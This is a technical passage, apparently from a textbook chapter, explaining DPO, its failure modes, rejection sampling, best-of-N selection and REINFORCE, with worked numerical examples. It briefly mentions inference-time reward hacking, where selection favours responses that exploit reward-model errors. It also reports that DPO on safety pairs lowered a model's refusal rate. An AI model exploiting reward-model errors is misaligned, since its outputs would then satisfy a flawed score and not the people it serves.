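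This is the reward-model loss with a different score. The policy's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), measures how much more probable training has made a response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to the per-prompt offset.

| | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log σ(chosen score − rejected score) | The same |
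| What computes the score | A linear head on the last hidden state | β times the log of the policy's probability over the reference probability |
| Result of training | A scorer for use in a later stage | A policy that is ready to use |

The DPO gradient also raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · (1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and σ(Δ) is 0.5 for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the factor 1 − σ(Δ).

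A small β implies a large change in probability. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Because responses consist of many tokens, the change per token can be small. If each response has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.025 and lower that of each token in the rejected response by the same amount.

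DPO does not require the policy to generate text during training. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO-based training and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### When the two routes give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to optimise the standard RLHF objective exactly. In the three-response example, this is true under ideal conditions. With enough labels on every pair, the fair response beats the weak one in 73.1% of comparisons, and the good response beats the weak one in 88.1%. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the fair and good responses exceed that of the weak one by 1 and 2. At β = 1, the only policy with those gaps gives the weak, fair and good responses probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The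 result depends on three premises, each of which can fail.

The training pairs have to cover the responses that the policy might give. Suppose labellers compared only the weak and fair responses. At β = 1, minimizing the loss then sets the odds between these two at 1.63 to 1, but the loss is the same whether the policy gives the third response 1% or 99% of the time. The loss would therefore not stop the policy from giving the third response even if it were nonsense.

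*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this difference. Offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of pairs, require global coverage, meaning that no policy can give any response more than C times its probability under the reference policy, for some constant C. Reinforcement learning requires such a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. It samples from the current policy and measures the divergence on those samples, so drifting towards a rare response increases the KL penalty.

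The protection depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsensical response once in a million times and the reward model overrates that response by 5 points. At β = 1, the error multiplies the response's probability by about 150, which still leaves it below 0.02%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the nonsensical response dominates the optimal policy. Song and colleagues also note that limiting the KL divergence is not enough by itself, because errors on rare responses can grow exponentially.

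Language models can't realistically satisfy global coverage as stated, because the constant C would have to exceed a billion for a response with a probability of one in a billion. DPO works in practice because the probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so training on some pairs changes the probabilities of other responses in a useful direction. Song and colleagues built HyPO, a hybrid that trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and measures the KL divergence on fresh, unlabelled samples. In summarisation, it had a higher win rate than DPO and a smaller divergence from the reference policy.

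The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a network with shared parameters can represent only some of them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the network can express, and that which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

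Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO fits the reward gap between them by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the second response even though it has the highest reward.

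| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

In this example, DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even though the labels are correct and unlimited and the reference policy covers every response. Reinforcement learning with the true reward cannot do this at its optimum, because it can always keep the reference policy. A language model has billions of parameters, so it is far less constrained than the policy here, but it has even more possible responses than parameters. Gopalan and colleagues added auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to absorb what the policy cannot express. Their method, AuxDPO, consistently outperformed DPO in their experiments on language models.

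A limited reward model can mislead reinforcement learning too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that how the two routes diverge depends on which part is misspecified, and that a gap can also arise from differences in how efficiently they learn from limited data.

The remaining premise is exact optimisation, which is undesirable for ordinary datasets. Most pairs have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, without limit. A reward model trained this way becomes overconfident, but the KL penalty can still restrain the policy in the next stage. In DPO the implicit reward is the log-probability ratio, so an infinite gap means that the policy gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever β is. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the ideal solution, not during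 training. Developers therefore stop training early, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee connects a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

### A proposed condition on the reference policy

In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proposed a fourth premise. They argued that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For every pair this requires

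log [π_ref(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] > −(r_chosen − r_rejected)/β.

The condition can fail. In the three-response example at β = 4, the tilted policy gives the weak response 41% of the time and the good one 27%, because the penalty keeps it close to a reference policy that favours the weak one. DPO still reaches the same policy if the labels reflect how often people choose each response, so the two methods agree even though the optimum favours the weak response.

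The proof that the condition is necessary relies on a different assumption, that every label on a pair violating the condition favours the same response. Widening the gap on that pair then lowers the DPO loss below its value at the RLHF optimum, but the same is true of pairs that meet the condition when their labels are one-sided. The divergence comes from one-sided labels, which is the problem of exact optimisation again. The algebra behind DPO also holds whether or not the condition does, as an appendix to the paper states.

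For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset violated the condition. The reward term averaged only 0.20 nats, while the reference policy's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69. These log-odds are probably a poor measure of quality, because they compare whole responses, and a longer response can easily be dozens of nats less probable than a shorter one.

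Yang and colleagues also tested bad reference policies directly. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a conversation benchmark, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 15% to 17%. Their method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 24% to 28%. DPO inherits enough of the reference policy's faults to matter in practice, even if the theorem does not explain why.

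### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both fall. If the chosen response goes from −10 to −12 and the rejected one from −11 to −18, the gap grows from 1 to 6, although the chosen response is now about seven times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

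They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. After they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. A simplified model with one number per word shows how this can happen. Suppose the network scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training then widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by raising the hidden state. If the hidden state rises by 0.5, the loss improves because "Never" falls by 1.5 and "No" by only 1, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

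The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Pairs whose two responses had similar hidden states contributed most to this shift. Removing them prevented the damage more effectively than adding an imitation loss on the chosen responses.

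Near-identical pairs of responses that differ in one important detail are valuable for training a reward model. They are the riskiest pairs for DPO, because training on them can move probability from both responses to a third. This can't happen with a reward model, which doesn't assign probabilities to responses. A dataset curated for one method may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

However, the probability of a preferred response should sometimes fall. In the three-response example, labellers prefer the fair response to the weak one, yet the exact optimum at β = 0.5 lowers the fair response's probability from 0.3 to 0.163, because the good response is better still. Song and colleagues make the same point about datasets that contain only mediocre responses, where a policy that generalises well should lower the probability of both responses in a pair. It matters which responses gain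 probability instead, and the DPO loss does not measure this. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the decline on held-out test pairs, so it is not confined to memorised examples.

### The policy as a reward model

The implicit reward can rank responses, just as a separate reward model can. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two by training both kinds from the same six language models, which had one to eight billion parameters. They used the same pairs and the same loss, so the two kinds differed only in how the score was calculated.

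| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

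The implicit reward is less accurate than a separate reward model when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar. In a small controlled test, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far below chance.

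Two paraphrases usually have similar hidden states, so what a separate reward model learns about one carries over to the other. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a position sum to one, so making "Certainly" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "Sure", even though they mean the same thing here.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which counts against another possible explanation, that it has the harder job because it must learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but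 the same implicit reward model could not generate any correct cycles. Recognising correct answers requires only a relative increase in their probability, which can remain very small even after a large relative increase.

The implicit reward sometimes generalised better than separate reward models. With chat training data, it was ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and the paper does not establish why. Ranking accuracy also does not measure the quality of the text that a DPO policy writes. The results apply most clearly to systems that reuse a DPO policy as a scorer, and for ordinary chat a conventional reward head is the safer choice in those systems. The separate models also produced wider score gaps on a common scale, which should make policy-gradient training faster.

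### Related losses

Several methods still train directly on pairs but change the loss or the score. Raheja and Pochhi place DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in one family whose members differ only in the function of z, the gap between the implicit rewards. Yang and colleagues report the length-adjusted win rates below for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 13.5% before this training.

| Method | Loss | Reference policy in the score | Win rate |
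|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Yes | 25.1% |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Yes | 20.4% |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, 1 − z) | Yes, in this formulation | 15.1% |
| CPO | DPO's loss on plain log-probabilities, plus imitation of the chosen response | No | 16.0% |
| SimPO | −log σ of the gap in average log-probability per token, minus a margin | No | 25.9% |

SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the gap reaches 1, so pairs the policy already separates by that much have no further effect. IPO has a target gap of 1 and penalises overshooting it, so the optimum stays finite even when the labels always favour one response. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) saves memory by dropping the reference policy, and its imitation term counteracts the fall in the chosen response's probability. Constrained Preference Optimization, a different method by Yang and colleagues, has the same initials. SimPO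 averages over tokens so that longer responses do not score lower merely because of their length. The table covers only one model on one benchmark, and these methods' results depend heavily on tuning.

Contrastive Preference Learning instead changes the model of human choice, assuming that people prefer behaviour with less regret, meaning behaviour that loses less compared with what the best policy would have done. A chess player who defends a lost position perfectly gets a poor result but has low regret. When the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy varied, the regret of each action follows directly from its log-probability under the best policy, so the method can again train a policy with a contrastive loss and no reward model. The distinction between regret and reward matters most for tasks with many steps. When a whole response counts as one action, the two differ only by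 an amount that depends on the prompt, so both rank responses in the same order.

### Fresh pairs from the current policy

Developers can avoid some of DPO's problems by collecting new pairs as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the simplest version, in which each batch of pairs comes from the current policy and the update uses the ordinary DPO loss. Sampling from the current policy addresses the coverage problem directly. If a nonsensical response that no earlier pair contained reaches a probability of 30%, it will appear in about half of the new pairs. Labellers will reject it, and the next update will lower its probability.

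The evidence for using fresh pairs is fairly strong. Song and colleagues cite one study that tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that on-policy sampling was essential. They cite another that favoured combining on-policy sampling with contrastive losses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the policy's intermediate responses as a bridge between the original data and the responses the policy eventually gives. It also cites findings that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO.

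Fresh pairs need new labels, though, and these usually come from a reward model or a language-model judge, which removes much of DPO's simplicity. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less work: generate one batch of responses from the policy before training, and mix the resulting pairs with an existing dataset. When developers train on the two kinds of data separately, the order can matter. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers rarely put the on-policy stage first, because training would then end on responses from other models and bring back the mismatch that fresh pairs are meant to reduce.

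Repeated rounds also change what β means. In that paper's experiments, each round uses the policy from the start of the round as its reference. If the rewards stay the same, the tilts multiply. In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A second round gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which is the optimum for a single round at β = 0.5. Ten rounds would be equivalent to a single round at β = 0.1. A penalty that looks strong in each round can therefore let the policy move far from the original model.

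## Rejection sampling and best-of-N selection

Developers can also sample from the reward-tilted policy without training a new model, by drawing responses from the reference policy and using the reward to decide which to keep. This is called rejection sampling. Lambert traces the term to computational statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and discarding some draws to imitate a more complicated one. Papers on language models use the term for three different procedures.

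| Procedure | How it selects | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rejection sampling | Accepts each response with a probability that depends on its reward | Samples from the reward-tilted policy |
| Best-of-N | Returns the highest-scoring of N responses | One response, with the model unchanged |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Keeps high-scoring responses to many prompts | A new model trained to imitate them |

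### Exact rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward any response to the prompt x can get. The sampler draws a response y from the reference policy and a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β), the sampler returns the response. Otherwise it discards the response and draws again.

Take the earlier example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the sampler accepts 37.8% of draws.

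| Response | Reference probability | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.179 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.292 |
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.529 |

The last column is exactly the reward-tilted policy. To prove this in general, note that a single draw produces y and accepts it with probability

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β).

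Summing over all responses gives the acceptance rate, Z(x) · exp(−r_max/β), where Z(x) is the constant that normalises the tilted policy. Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels exp(−r_max/β) and leaves

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) = π*(y|x).

The sampler doesn't need to calculate Z(x). The arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores for each prompt doesn't matter either, because it shifts r and r_max equally.

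The sampler needs r_max, which nobody knows for a real language model. An estimate that is too high wastes draws but leaves the distribution unchanged. Using 3 instead of 2 in the example lowers the acceptance rate to 13.9%. An estimate that is too low changes the distribution. With a value of 1, the sampler always accepts the fair and good responses, so it no longer favours the good one over the fair one, and the good response's share falls from 53% to 29%.

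The average number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). In the example this is 2.6 at β = 1 and 4.0 at β = 0.5. It can never exceed 5, because one draw in five gives the good response and the sampler always accepts it. The average can rise much higher for a language model, which may give its highest-scoring response only once in a billion draws. Suppose the rewards of its responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, cut off 5 points above the mean. The sampler then needs about 90 draws at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of sampler at every step of generation and also concludes that strong optimisation makes plain rejection sampling computationally infeasible. It proposes learned baselines that adapt the acceptance probabilities.

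### Preference pairs from the tilted policy

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this sampler to choose training pairs for contrastive losses such as DPO's, a method they call RSO. They argue that because the DPO loss estimates the optimal policy, its training pairs should ideally come from that policy. With limited data, pairs from the tilted policy concentrate training on responses the final model is likely to give, though under ideal conditions the source of the pairs would make no difference.

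"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" describes a method that samples 64 candidate responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model. The reward model compares two responses at a time, so it compares every candidate with the same randomly chosen baseline response. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts each candidate's predicted probability of winning into a score. Rejection sampling uses these scores to reduce the 64 candidates to 8, which form four pairs, and the reward model labels the better response in each pair.

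The algorithm uses the highest score among the remaining candidates in place of r_max, so every round accepts at least the top-scoring candidate. With β = 0.5, three candidates that score 2.0, 1.5 and 0 have acceptance chances of 100%, 37% and 2%. If only the first is accepted, the algorithm removes it and uses 1.5 as the new maximum, which raises the other two candidates' chances to 100% and 5%. However, the selection matches the tilted policy only approximately, and the proof that it does so assumes an unlimited number of candidates.

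The table shows results for a policy with 770 million parameters trained with the DPO loss. A language-model judge compared its responses with the human-written or human-preferred text in the dataset, and people separately chose the best of the three systems' responses.

| Source of training pairs | Summaries: wins with judge | Summaries: chosen by people | Dialogue: wins with judge | Dialogue: chosen by people |
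|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Samples from the fine-tuned model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Rejection sampling | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

In dialogue, most of the improvement measured by the judge came from replacing the old pairs with the model's own responses, labelled by the reward model. The rejection step added only 1.4 points. Its benefit was clearer in human ratings than in the judge's scores, especially for summaries. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the step added 0.3 points for summaries and 3.5 for dialogue.

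Training on pairs made from 8 selected candidates also worked better than using all 64, which gave a win rate of 68.8% on summaries, about 3 points lower. Liu and colleagues tried four values of β for the sampler, and 0.5 gave the best results according to the reward model. At β = 0 the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, which is what most RLHF papers mean by rejection sampling.

### The distribution of best-of-N responses

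Best-of-N always takes the same number of samples and needs neither r_max nor β. Its output distribution follows from a short argument, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out under the assumption that no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N of them do, which has probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that all N score lower than y gives

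π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the three-response example, F is 0.5 for the weak response, 0.8 for the fair one and 1 for the good one. With N = 4, the probabilities of selecting them are 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347 and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590. The weak response is selected only if all four draws produce it.

### Distance from the reference policy and win rate

For years, papers used a simple formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy:

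KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula for the divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy can be derived by ranking each response by u, the share of reference responses that score lower. If each response is very rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under best-of-N, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

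The formula gives a divergence of 0.636 nats for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64. Each further doubling of N adds about 0.69 nats, so reaching 10 nats would require about 60,000 samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In the three-response example with N = 4, the true divergence is 0.560 nats. The gap grows with N because once best-of-N returns the good response nearly every time, further samples change little. At N = 64, the true divergence is 1.61 nats, about half the formula's value.

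The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats at N = 64. That condition is realistic for a long essay, but the formula can be very inaccurate for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model often repeats the same answer. Published plots that use the formula therefore tend to show best-of-N as further from the reference policy than it is.

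When a judge compares a best-of-N response with a single response from the reference policy, the best-of-N win rate also has a simple upper limit. All N + 1 responses are drawn from the same policy and are equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. Repeated responses produce ties, which count as half a win and lower the rate. In the three-response example with N = 4, the win rate is 77.3%.

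These figures hold only if the same reward is used to select and judge the responses. A win rate of 98.5% under the reward model could be much lower with human judges.

Beirami and colleagues also analysed a sampler that draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses passes, the sampler needs 1/w draws on average, has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and diverges from the reference policy by log(1/w) nats. With four draws on average, its win rate is 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but its divergence is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. If w is chosen to match the divergence of best-of-4, its win rate is 73.5%. The threshold sampler therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but a lower one for the same divergence.

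### When best-of-N comes close to the tilted policy

The reward-tilted policy has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, so it is a useful benchmark for best-of-N. In the three-response example, the tilted policy has the same divergence as best-of-4 when β is about 0.72.

| Policy | Weak | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.53 | 0.560 |
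| Tilted, β = 0.72 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.652 | 1.55 | 0.560 |

The average rewards differ by only 0.022. A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a policy stays within the same KL limit and its average reward is at most ε below the tilted policy's, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. Here the bound is 0.022/0.72, or about 0.03 nats.

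Best-of-N matches the tilted policy exactly for one shape of reward. The factor N · u^(N−1) equals N · exp((N − 1) · log u), which is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as β. When individual responses are rare, best-of-N is therefore the exact solution of a KL-penalised problem whose reward depends only on a response's rank. It also solves the problem for the original reward if that reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only case of exact equality when rewards are continuous. In this case, rewards have a maximum, and a random response's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is 3 points, best-of-4 equals the tilted policy at β = 1, and best-of-7 equals it at β = 0.5.

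Best-of-N does worse when the gaps between rewards vary a lot in size, because it uses only the order of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820 and reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time, although it is only slightly better than the worst, and averages a reward of 0.24. A tilted policy with the same divergence from the reference returns the middle response 19% of the time and averages 0.32, because it puts more probability on the best response.

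Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N and the tilted policy become equivalent as responses grow longer, if the model draws every token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local contributions. They showed that the divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, goes to zero.

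These theorems are weak evidence about ordinary use. They set N to the exponential of the KL limit, and that limit grows in proportion to response length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response would need about 22,000 samples and a 400-token response about 485 million. The reward is also rarely a sum of local contributions, since a single wrong digit can ruin a long solution. The total divergence may keep growing while the divergence per token shrinks.

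The case for best-of-N is stronger when the goal is a high win rate, which depends only on the order of the rewards. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derived the highest win rate possible at each KL divergence and found that best-of-N nearly reaches it. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the best possible policy would win 80.4% of comparisons, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4.

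In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate even when the reward model is imperfect. They measured the reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses. Earlier theory had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured average true reward and assumed that the reward model's scores were numerically close to the true ones. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal when people only compare responses. If N is too large, best-of-N can still select responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

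Best-of-N ignores the size of the gaps between rewards, which can be an advantage or a drawback. If the good response in the first example had a reward of 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return it 59% of the time, while the tilted policy at β = 1 would return it more than 99.9% of the time. Favoring the response that strongly is right if the reward of 10 is accurate, but dangerous if the reward model made a mistake.

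### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N takes into account the size of the reward gaps between responses, which ordinary best-of-N ignores. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. The method approaches ordinary best-of-N as β approaches zero, and the reference policy as β grows, because the choice among the N responses becomes uniform. For a fixed β, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the reward-tilted policy as N increases.

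With N = 4 and β = 1, the three-response example gives probabilities of 0.262, 0.338 and 0.401. These are roughly halfway between the reference policy's probabilities and the tilted policy's, which are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The method falls short of the tilted policy because it can only choose among the responses it has drawn, and 41% of the time none of the four is the good one.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's divergence from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. By this bound, 28 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats at β = 1, but about 550,000 are needed for the same guarantee at β = 0.1. The dependence on 1/N cannot be improved in general. Like exact rejection sampling, soft best-of-N can need many samples when the policy is strongly tilted, because such a policy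 depends on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. With too few draws, the exact sampler returns nothing, while soft best-of-N returns a response from a distribution that is less tilted than intended.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these methods with Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and returns the highest-scoring response. This lets developers adjust the strength of selection continuously by changing the average number of samples.

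### Fine-tuning on the selected responses

Best-of-N samples N responses for every request, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning does its sampling once and trains the model on the selected responses. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as moving computation from inference into training. For example, sampling 64 responses to each of 10,000 prompts for fine-tuning takes 640,000 responses. Best-of-64 generates as many for its first 10,000 requests and 64 more for each request after that.

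Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning, with no standard implementation. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the prompts, often from the earlier supervised fine-tuning set, and train or choose a reward model.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every response.
4. Select the responses to keep, sometimes after removing duplicates.
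5. Fine-tune the model on them with the ordinary imitation loss.

Developers can keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or pool all the responses and keep those with the highest scores overall. Lambert compares these two selection rules on five prompts with four responses each.

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Kept: top per prompt | Kept: top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
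| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

Both rules keep five responses. Pooling raises their average score from 0.76 to 0.78 by replacing the best response to prompt 5 with the second-best response to prompt 3. But this replacement relies on comparing scores across prompts, and preference data do not determine how those scores compare. If the reward model's arbitrary offset for prompt 5 were 0.25 higher, pooling would keep two responses to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1, while the top response to each prompt would stay the same.

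In RSO, such an offset can come from the scoring method. Each response is scored relative to a randomly chosen baseline response, so a poor baseline raises the scores of all the other responses to that prompt. Fixed cutoffs have the same weakness as pooling. Liu and colleagues compared RSO with both a cutoff and the top-per-prompt rule. Fine-tuning on responses with a normalised score above 0.7 gave summaries that beat the reference text 34% of the time, compared with 54% for the top response per prompt. A cutoff can also admit several mediocre responses to one prompt, so the gap may not be due only to comparing scores across prompts.

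A verifier's scores are comparable across prompts because 1 always means correct. Keeping every correct response and discarding the rest is also a form of exact rejection sampling. It accepts correct responses with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability 0, so the accepted responses follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule by treating the model's reasoning as an unobserved variable between the question and the answer.

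They also point out that giving every prompt the same number of samples favours easy prompts. With eight samples each, a prompt with a 90% pass rate yields 7.2 correct responses on average and one with a 10% pass rate yields 0.8, so the easy prompt supplies nine-tenths of the accepted responses. A prompt with a 1% pass rate yields no correct responses 92% of the time. Keeping one correct response per prompt reduces the imbalance, but doesn't help when none of a prompt's responses are correct. Yao and colleagues instead vary the number of samples per prompt, based on its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients.

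Fine-tuning on a model's own responses may change the model even if the selection is useless, so Lambert recommends training a second model as a control, on responses chosen at random from the same samples. The random set matches the reward-selected set in the number of responses, either in total or per prompt. If the model trained on the reward-selected set does no better than the control, the reward model or the samples are not providing a useful signal.

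Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling each new batch from the latest model. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, one round of top-per-prompt selection with N = 4 would replace F(y) with F(y)⁴. A second round would raise that to the fourth power, giving F(y)¹⁶, which is best-of-16 from the original model. Three rounds would match best-of-64 with 12 samples per prompt in total.

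## What fine-tuning on accepted responses maximises

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate accepted responses, but its first update on a fresh batch is also a policy-gradient update for a pass-or-fail reward. The function of the pass rate that this update increases depends on how developers average over the batch.

### REINFORCE

Let J be the policy's average reward on a prompt x:

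J = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y).

The rewards do not depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x). Nobody can compute this sum over every possible response. However, ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, so π · ∇ log π can replace ∇π:

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. The algorithm draws a response, scores it, and moves the parameters in proportion to the reward times ∇ log π(y|x). Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

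Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that ∇ log π(y|x) is also the supervised learning update on an example y. If a verifier returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong responses contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update and each correct one contributes an ordinary supervised update. Sampling a batch, deleting the wrong responses and taking one fine-tuning step on the rest is therefore a REINFORCE step.

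### What the wrong responses contribute

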